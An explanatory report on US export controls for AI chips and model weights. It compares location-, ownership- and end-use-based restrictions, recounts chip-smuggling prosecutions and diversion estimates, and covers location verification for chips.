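# Geography, ownership or end use as the basis for restricting AI capabilities

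## What is restricted, and three ways to say who is covered

Restrictions on AI capabilities are rules that keep certain people, companies or countries from obtaining advanced artificial intelligence or the means to build it. The United States has the most extensive ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on goods with both civil and military uses, began requiring a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It has changed the rules every year since. Companies that sell AI also restrict which customers may use their models.

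A rule restricting AI capabilities can define whom it covers by where the chips or the user are, who owns the user, or what the user does with the capability. A customer who fails one of these tests may easily pass the other two, so the choice of test largely determines whom the rule stops and what it costs to apply.

### Chips, weights and access

An AI model is a program that turns input, such as a question, into output, such as an answer, through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration and never enforced, describes how developers make one. They first design the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of the operations, and write it as code. At this point the output is mostly meaningless. They then train the model by feeding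 it large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates the output and adjusts the model weights, the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. Training the most advanced models takes large clusters of specialized chips. A regulator can therefore control the chips, the weights that come out of training, or access to the finished model.

Chips are physical goods that a supplier ships. BIS grades them by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800. Under the 2025 rule, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip in the strictest category, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fell into it if their performance per unit of area was high enough. Customers can also use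 chips without possessing them, by renting computing over a network from a data center that keeps the chips. Export lawyers call this remote access.

Model weights are stored as a file, and whoever holds a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or consent. BIS focused on weights because architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. It also warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously".

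Most users never handle chips or weights. They send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers, either through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's own software to the model. The 2025 rule put no new restrictions on this kind of access. BIS presented this as a merit of controlling where weights and large clusters are physically located, because people around the world could still use even the most capable models.

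How a capability is delivered also affects how much control the supplier keeps. A shipped chip is in one place at a time, so an inspector can in principle examine it, but the seller has usually given up control of it permanently. A copied file may be in many places, and nobody can recall it. The supplier of a served model keeps control of it, since it can refuse further requests, and it may also have a record of earlier ones.

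### Export, license and knowledge

The legal vocabulary developed around shipping. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS applies, sending an item out of the United States is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or its use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. For example, a server is exported when it goes from Texas to Singapore, reexported when it goes on to Malaysia, and transferred in-country when it passes to a second company there. US rules still apply to the item after it leaves the United States, so the later steps can require US government permission even when no American takes part. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", which makes nationality another possible basis for restriction.

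Permission is either a license, which BIS issues on application, or a license exception, which is a standing authorization for transactions that meet stated conditions. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review license applications alongside BIS, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations.

In these regulations an "item" is a commodity, software or technology. The definition omits services, which left a gap that the law firm Wiley traces in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS treated making software available for download abroad as an export, but not letting foreigners use software that stayed on an American server. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Under that reading, a Chinese company could rent the same chips in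 another country that nobody could ship to it without a license. A November 2026 rule narrowed the gap for large data centers.

Many prohibitions apply only if the seller knows something, for instance that a buyer will pass the chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the regulations' list of definitions, defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. The authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. A seller who gets an order for thousands of servers from a tiny trading firm and deliberately avoids asking why may therefore be treated as knowing that the firm is not the real user. The bureau's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than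 not" and adding a "reasonable person" standard, which looks to what a sensible seller would have realized. The text in force in August 2026 still has the older phrase. Criminal liability requires willfulness, a higher bar than knowledge in this sense, as a post on the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement notes.

Sanctions and financial regulation involve the same difficulty, because the supplier sees a name, an address and a stated reason, and has to work out whether the customer is acting for somebody else. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks the assets of sanctioned governments, companies and people, and restricts Americans' dealings with them. Financial regulators require banks to find out who their customers are, so that criminals cannot move money under other names. AI policy has borrowed two terms from these fields. A company's beneficial owner is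 the person who really owns or controls it, whoever is named on paper. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a supplier takes to establish who a customer is and what the customer does.

### The three bases

A location-based restriction depends on the country where an item is sent or where its user is, usually as set out in a list of countries. The most important list for AI is Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. AI chip rules usually add Macau. People typically get around such a list through diversion, which means moving a lawfully exported item to a forbidden place, user or use.

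An ownership-based restriction depends on who owns a company, or on where it or its parent is headquartered. The parent that counts is often the ultimate parent, at the top of the ownership chain, rather than an intermediate company. BIS has used this test for AI chips since October 2023, when it began requiring licenses anywhere in the world for companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is.

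Whether an end-use restriction applies depends on what someone uses an item or service for. Most such rules would forbid using it to design a missile but not to sort holiday photographs.

Lists of named companies do not belong to just one of these three categories. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports need a license. It generally lists a company because of what the company has done or might do, but a seller only has to check whether the buyer's name is on the list. If a listed company founds a subsidiary under a different name, the seller also has to consider who owns the buyer.

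### One customer, three answers

A hypothetical company is registered in Singapore and has its office and staff there, and a parent company in Beijing owns all of it. It rents AI chips in a data center in Malaysia and uses them to train a recommender, the software that picks which products an online shop shows each visitor.

The chips are in Malaysia and the user is in Singapore. Neither country is in Country Group D:5, so a rule based on that list alone would not cover the company. A rule based on the location of the ultimate parent would cover it, because the parent is in Beijing, but a rule based only on the company's own headquarters would not, because they are in Singapore. An end-use restriction aimed at weapons or surveillance would not apply, because the company's purpose is to sell more shoes.

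Small changes in the facts reverse these answers. If the parent sells the company to a Singaporean investor, the ownership test no longer covers it, even though the same engineers continue the same work on the same machines. If the parent keeps the company but the engineers switch the chips from shoes to military satellite images, the result changes only under an end-use restriction, and only if someone is monitoring how the chips are used.

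The US rule of November 2026, as summarized in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies all three tests to a customer like this one. A large enough rental would need a license because the customer's parent company is in Beijing, but using the chips for a shopping recommender exempts it. The chips themselves also need a license to enter Malaysia, unless they are going to a company with an American headquarters or ultimate parent.

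### Why rules use stand-ins

A regulator's main concern is seldom location or ownership itself. When BIS restricted chips in 2022, its stated concern was that certain foreign military and intelligence services would use AI to speed up military planning, improve autonomous weapons systems, radar and jamming, and monitor citizens. Its controls were based mainly on destination and, a year later, also on where a company was headquartered. BIS used the country and the parent company as proxies for the user and the use, which a seller cannot see.

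Laws often use such stand-ins. A speed limit restricts some drivers who would be safe going faster and allows others who are dangerous at lower speeds, but police can measure speed and can't measure danger. The problem is harder with chips, because the same hardware can train a recommender or a targeting system, and nothing about it at the time of sale shows which it will do. That depends on what the buyer does later, and the buyer is the main source of evidence about it. An address or a share register already exists at the time of sale, and faking one takes some money and effort. Companies can also plan more easily with a country list than with rules that depend on an official's view of their intentions. This matters because Congress asked for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these controls.

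The best argument for restricting by ownership is that a government may have power over the parent company. A parent in Beijing may have no interest in weapons when its subsidiary signs the rental contract, but it may have to hand over whatever the subsidiary has trained if the Chinese state later demands it. The parent's location indicates this risk, which even an honest statement of purpose would leave out.

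People can change the marker and keep the substance. *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a technical example. The 2022 controls relied partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, released two versions for the Chinese market that stayed below the limit, and in 2023 BIS had to extend the controls to cover them. Company structures caused a similar problem. BIS had listed some affiliates of the Chinese technology company Huawei, while others that appeared independent carried on with few or no restrictions. Direct tests of use have not obviously worked better. The paper also describes an advanced Chinese chip factory and an older-generation one linked by an automated track that carried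 wafers from one to the other, so a rule that treated the two differently made little sense in practice.

Ownership can also be the concern itself, rather than a stand-in for end use. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. If that lead is the goal, any gain in a Chinese company's AI capability counts as a loss, whatever the company intends to do with it. The November 2026 rule is somewhere in between. Its stated aim is to hinder companies from countries of concern in training advanced models, but it exempts recommenders because BIS does not see the same threat in them. People sometimes disagree about whether a rule blocks too much because they disagree about its goal.

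### Yardsticks

Readers can compare rules that otherwise have little in common by asking whom each rule misses, whom it wrongly blocks, what must be checked, how often, and by whom.

Reducing misses usually means more wrongful blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies want to rent chips and 20 of them would put the chips to a feared use. A rule bars the 200 companies that have a parent in a listed country, including 15 of those 20. The rule misses 5 and wrongly blocks 185, or about 12 for each one it rightly stops. It is worth having if one feared use does more harm than 12 refusals to harmless customers. Nearly everyone would accept that ratio if the feared use were nuclear weapons, but fewer would if it were a somewhat better logistics system for an army. In reality nobody knows how many companies would put the chips to a feared use, so estimates of either error are rough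 at best.

It isn't always obvious what to check, because "the customer" may be several parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its guidance on data centers that different companies may own the building, own the chips, provide the security and use the computing. The invented company also has a parent, which is another party to consider.

How often a restriction needs checking depends on how fast the fact it relies on can change. A destination needs a check at shipment and perhaps an inspection later, ownership needs another check after shares are sold, and end use can change overnight. Restrictions on remote access make compliance a continuing job. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes them as a shift from blocking single shipments to managing the accumulation and use of computing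 over time.

Private companies are responsible for most of this screening. A US licensing policy of January 2026 for certain AI chips bound for China, published in the Federal Register, gives the task even to the recipient in China. As a condition of the license, the recipient must run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

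## Location: country lists and diversion through third countries

A location-based restriction is the easiest kind for a seller to follow. A company that wants to sell an AI server abroad classifies it by comparing its chips with the thresholds in the regulations, then looks up the destination. If that class needs a license for that country and no license exception fits, the company applies to BIS and waits for a decision. Otherwise it checks the buyer's name against the Entity List and similar lists, declares the shipment to customs and sends the server. The rules apply to the final destination, so a server that passes through Singapore on its way to Shenzhen is an export to China.

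A seller applying a country list needs only the product's specifications and the delivery address, which it already has and customs officers can check. Nobody has to trace the buyer's shareholders or find out how the product will be used. The drawback is that a server can be moved to another country after it reaches that address.

The list of countries to which AI chip exports require a license has changed several times. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the requirement covered China and certain companies on the Entity List in October 2022. A year later, BIS extended it to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which together include Russia, Central Asia, Vietnam and most of the Middle East. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not added, and several of the smuggling cases described below involved shipments through them.

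### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS replaced the list with the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the most powerful chips to any country, and then relaxed the requirement by degrees depending on where the buyer was. (It also covered the weights of the most advanced models.)

The rule gave its best terms to eighteen allies: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. BIS picked places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies there could keep buying without a license once they had signed a certification. The existing strict rules for Country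 Group D:5 and Macau did not change. Most of the rule deals with the remaining countries, whose terms fell in between.

The regulation states its limits in total processing performance (TPP). A White House fact sheet from the same week converted them into numbers of advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI runs on). The conversion matches Nvidia's H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800, so a limit of 790 million TPP comes to 50,000 chips.

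| Buyer in a country of the middle group | What it could obtain |
|---|---|
| Small buyer | About 1,700 chips a year without a license, if the exporter notified BIS |
| Larger buyer without approved status | A license, counted against a cap of about 50,000 chips for the whole country from 2025 to 2027 |
| Approved "national" operator | Up to about 320,000 chips by 2027, outside the country's cap |
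| Approved "universal" operator | No fixed number, but at most 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing in any one such country |

Poland was in the middle group. A Polish university that wanted 1,000 chips could have received them after a notice to BIS. A Polish cloud company that wanted 20,000 would have needed a license, and its order would have used up two fifths of Poland's three-year cap. The cap would then have blocked a second company's order for 40,000 unless that company became an approved operator.

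Approval depended on security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements that include the FedRAMP High standard, the strictest for civilian US government cloud services, and checks on staff, suppliers and ownership. The company that owned the chips had to apply, and BIS could demand written assurances from others that ran or guarded the building. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the eighteen allies could apply for universal status. Companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau could apply for national status.

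The fullest location-based system anyone has designed for AI also depended on ownership, evidently because BIS did not consider a buyer's location sufficient by itself. A German subsidiary of a Chinese company could not use the exception for Germany, because its parent's headquarters were outside the group of allies. Buyers in allied countries also had to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models.

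BIS defended the worldwide scope by citing press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in various countries where no license was needed. If BIS added one such country to its list, buyers could move to another. A worldwide requirement leaves them no unlisted country to move to, and it also lets the government learn where large clusters are and who owns them. BIS also hoped that keeping the biggest clusters and newest models in a few places at first would give people time to learn the risks of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the technology spread.

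The objections came from chip companies, cloud companies and governments. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were classed as close allies, although goods move freely among all of them. The default cap was the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta. In a February 2025 blog post, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would stop relying on American suppliers and turn to China. That would have defeated the purpose, since a cap works only if the buyer can't get chips elsewhere. There was little sign of an alternative in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. Smith's argument looks stronger over ten years, because a new chip industry needs an assured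 foreign market.

The rule wrongly restricted many buyers in order to miss fewer cases of diversion. Almost all the buyers in the middle group had nothing to do with China. BIS tried to soften this with an exception for small orders and a route to approved status, but to get that status a company had to meet American government security standards, even if the only reason to suspect it was its location.

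The caps were never tested, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. BIS said that the rule would have burdened companies and had hurt relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. The 2023 list stayed in force, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department added a license requirement for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The evidence on how location-based restrictions perform therefore comes from the narrower list, and much of it from criminal cases.

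### Operation Gatekeeper

Large-scale smuggling of AI chips seems to have begun soon after BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. Gregory Allen told the US House science committee in written testimony in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at *The Information* interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of having completed deals worth more than $100 million.

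In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a case it called Operation Gatekeeper in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would get them, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

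Court documents that The Wire China (2026) examined show how one purchase worked. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 circuit boards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. On paper, this was a sale to a company in Texas. Export rules do not apply to domestic sales, so at this stage there was no foreign destination to check.

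Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. According to the complaint against Gong, front buyers obtained chips by saying they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, SANDKYAN, and shipped the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organize inspectors for the relabeled goods and told them not to mention China. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The department did not explain in its announcement how investigators first found the network. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for February 2026. The charges against Gong and Yuan were still only allegations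 at that point.

The Wire China notes that on the day of the announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. The H200 was one of the two chips Hsu had smuggled. The timing is awkward for prosecutors, but the smuggling was still an offense, because a license system is meant to let the government decide which sales go ahead and on what terms.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case so far concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

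The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged diversion route through a genuine buyer in a permitted country. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in the company's own name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan, and from there they went to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way over 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

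The buyer was too small to house so many servers, which might have exposed it. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports from the indictment that Supermicro's compliance staff inspected in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers. According to prosecutors, these were non-working physical copies that the defendants had set out in a rented warehouse after the real servers had gone. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others on December 18, 2025 using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

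An observer quoted in Fortune (2026) said the compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme. BIS suspected a problem before the public did, since it put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment. Even so, the servers that prosecutors can trace to China in the spring of 2025 left several months before either inspection.

Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. Under the plea agreement, Sun must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*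 (2026) says part of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used other companies as a front so that the orders would not appear to come from Megaspeed.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over a related trade, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Such cases matter for location-based restrictions because American investigators cannot search a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia without the local government's cooperation.

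### Smaller cases

Other American cases follow much the same pattern at a smaller scale. In November 2025, federal agents arrested four men over chips that allegedly traveled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China (Gerut, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, 2025). The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Florida real estate company that, prosecutors said, had never completed a real estate deal. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, and the papers seemed valid when the goods left because exports to those countries did not require a license then. Three people charged in March 2026 had allegedly planned to ship through Thailand (NTD, *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI*, 2026). In a much bigger case that autumn, the authorities arrested the owner of a California technology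 company over more than $300 million worth of servers (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

Sending the chips to China without a license was illegal throughout, so none of these schemes depended on a gap in the definition of a forbidden destination. The defendants relied on the seller and the customs service checking the destination only once, when the goods leave. A license requirement for Malaysia would have helped by bringing BIS in before the shipment, but BIS would have been reading an application from the same buyer with the same false papers. It would have had to ask whether a company with no large data center needed $2.5 billion worth of servers, which is a question about the customer and its purposes.

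Prosecution is also slow and uncertain. EconoTimes compares five cases with a total of 14 defendants. Some have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but in one a court excluded key evidence.

### How many chips got through

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. CNAS describes the result as a distribution of possible outcomes extrapolated from known cases, not a count of confirmed ones.

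The method is to multiply the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing and AI, used inputs from CNAS and assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and including the rest raises the total to about 144,000. The number of sellers has some support, because reporters counted them by checking online marketplaces and phoning people. The volume per seller is much less certain, as its sixtyfold range suggests.

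Epoch AI also estimated the total by collecting alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, then adjusting for undiscovered ones. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, a unit that expresses each chip's speed as a multiple of an H100's. To estimate the total, Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion comes to light, with a middle value of 25 percent.

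The estimate of total smuggling depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists find 80 percent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are at best loosely comparable.

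Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 over the same two years, well inside Epoch AI's interval. Both estimates borrow from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

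The total from known cases also calls for caution because two alleged cases, Supermicro's and Megaspeed's, make up about nine tenths of it. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the chips the company imported and the chips Nvidia could find in its data centers, and the missing chips may not be in China. Epoch AI allowed for that in its model. It also treated the company that bought from Supermicro as separate from Megaspeed, which seemed right in April 2026. But the December indictment ties some of the Supermicro defendants to Megaspeed's orders, so the total may count some servers twice.

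Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled per year rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their total computing power tripled, because smugglers had switched to Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation. A customs service that only counted chips would have missed most of that growth.

Prices help to explain the demand. Before April 2025 Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the controls. They bought almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100s, so they paid around $80,000 for each H100-equivalent. By Epoch AI's estimates the Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. Even at twice that price, which is near the top of the markups that brokers reported, smuggled computing was less than half as expensive as the lawful kind.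 (The comparison is a little unfair to the H20, whose strength is fast memory, which speeds up running a finished model.)

A rule can still have an effect when some buyers evade it. At the median estimate, smuggling added a little over 50% to the supply of chips that China made itself or bought lawfully. Chinese buyers paid a markup for smuggled chips and went without the manufacturer's warranty and support. The proportion of purchases that the controls stopped is unknown, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese buyers would have bought in an open market.

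### Sanctioned goods on their way to Russia

Trade with Russia offers a better measure of diversion because it involved many more goods and customs services publish the figures. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and their partners banned exports of thousands of products to Russia, but most other countries did not. European exports to Russia's neighbors then rose sharply.

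A rise in exports to those neighbors is weak evidence of diversion on its own, because many Russians and some companies had moved there, taking their spending with them, and a booming Kazakhstan would import more of everything. In *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, therefore used monthly export figures for detailed product categories to compare sanctioned and unsanctioned products going to the same countries, before and after the sanctions. If exports of unsanctioned goods to Kazakhstan rise by 40 percent and exports of sanctioned goods by 80 percent, growth in Kazakhstan can explain the 40 percent but does not easily explain the difference.

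The study found such a difference for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and exports from these countries to Russia rose at the same time, which is consistent with goods passing through them to Russia. But the additional trade was small compared with the fall in direct exports, so it replaced only part of what Russia had lost. Customs figures cannot show that a particular machine tool in Bishkek went on to Moscow, and they miss goods declared for Kazakhstan but unloaded in Russia on the way. The study also leaves out larger channels, above all China and Turkey.

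The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies reported in 2025 that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by about 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against about 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect Russians ordering better models. When prices rise this much, the value of trade can understate the fall in quantity. The Kyiv School of Economics and its partners calculated that in the first ten months of 2023 the value of Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield was only about 10 percent below its level before the sanctions. If prices had risen by half in the meantime, the number of items would have fallen by 40 percent.

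Diversion raises the price of restricted goods, much like a tax, and the effect depends on what the buyer needs. A missile contains a few hundred dollars' worth of foreign electronics, so its maker will readily pay double. Training an advanced AI model takes tens of thousands of chips at around $30,000 each, so doubling the price halves the number of chips a given budget can buy. Russian importers can also find their parts at many distributors worldwide, whereas nearly all the best AI chips come from one company. For both reasons, a leaky location-based restriction should hinder AI training more than missile production. However, an AI chip is worth far more by weight than most of what Russia smuggles, so a few successful shipments can make a large difference.

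### Asking the chip where it is

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case fooled inspectors because they were counting boxes and reading stickers. Allen's testimony describes an earlier version of the trick, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other servers. Location verification would check the location of the chip itself.

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describe a way to check a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A server at a known place, which they call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature shows that this particular chip replied, and the landmark measures how long the reply took.

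No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds in all, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip can be no farther away than

distance ≤ 300 × *t* / 2 kilometers.

If a chip in Kuala Lumpur responds to a landmark server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds, it must be within 900 kilometers of the server, the farthest light could travel and return in that time. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the mainland. The actual distance is shorter than this limit because light in a fiber-optic cable travels at about two thirds of its full speed, cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delay.

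These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is outside China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in China, because it might be in Malaysia behind a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in Shenzhen, or it may not be installed yet. Hanoi is so close to the Chinese border that ruling out China for a chip there would take a very quick reply to a landmark in or near the city.

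The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted it, another device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Brass and Aarne therefore treat hardware security as a central question. Each reply also covers only one moment, so the landmark has to keep repeating the check, whereas a border check happens once.

Within those limits, the method would have caught what the audits missed, because a plastic copy of a server cannot sign anything and the real machines would have stopped responding or responded too late. BIS would have had a reason to ask questions within days of a shipment disappearing, though the method could not have recovered the servers.

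The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, with a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would require some form of location verification for exports of advanced chips, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted. The bill doesn't specify a verification method, which is sensible because the available methods have had little testing at scale.

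Chip companies worry about how customers would view a requirement to verify chips' locations. At the end of July 2025, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and argued in a blog post that adding them would create a vulnerability for hackers to exploit. A chip's location can be checked without a way to shut the chip down, but buyers may suspect that a government that obtains location checks will go on to seek shutdown functions.

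Nvidia has since developed its own monitoring software for data center operators, which it described in December 2025. Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, beginning with the Blackwell generation. Installing it is optional, and smugglers have no reason to, although honest operators with thousands of machines might want it because it also reports faults and overheating. It could become useful for enforcement if BIS made it a license condition, or if Nvidia refused further sales to large buyers whose chips did not report their location. Nvidia is under pressure to do more about diversion. According to EconoTimes, the company said on November 30, 2026 that it would appoint a compliance officer reporting to the board and to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was about to appear before both houses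 of Congress on export controls.

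## Ownership: headquarters, parent companies and the 50 percent line

An ownership-based restriction depends on who owns the buyer rather than where the goods are sent. If a Chinese company buys AI servers through a subsidiary in Thailand and keeps them there, a rule about shipments to China never applies. BIS addressed this for advanced chips in October 2023 by taking the buyer's parent company into account. Sellers then have to identify the parent, and a company can restructure its ownership more easily than it can move a data center.

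### Four tests that can disagree

A rule can treat a company as Chinese on four grounds. The first is the place of incorporation, the country under whose law the founders registered the company. Anyone can look that up in minutes, but it reveals little because founders can register almost anywhere. The second is the company's headquarters, the place from which managers run the business. The third is the headquarters of its ultimate parent. The fourth is how much of the company certain people own, or whether they control it by other means.

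Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and has its headquarters in Shenzhen. It has no parent company, and its largest shareholder, the Dutch investment company Prosus, owns more than a fifth of it. Tencent's shares trade in Hong Kong, and it is hard to tell how much of the company Chinese investors own on a given day.

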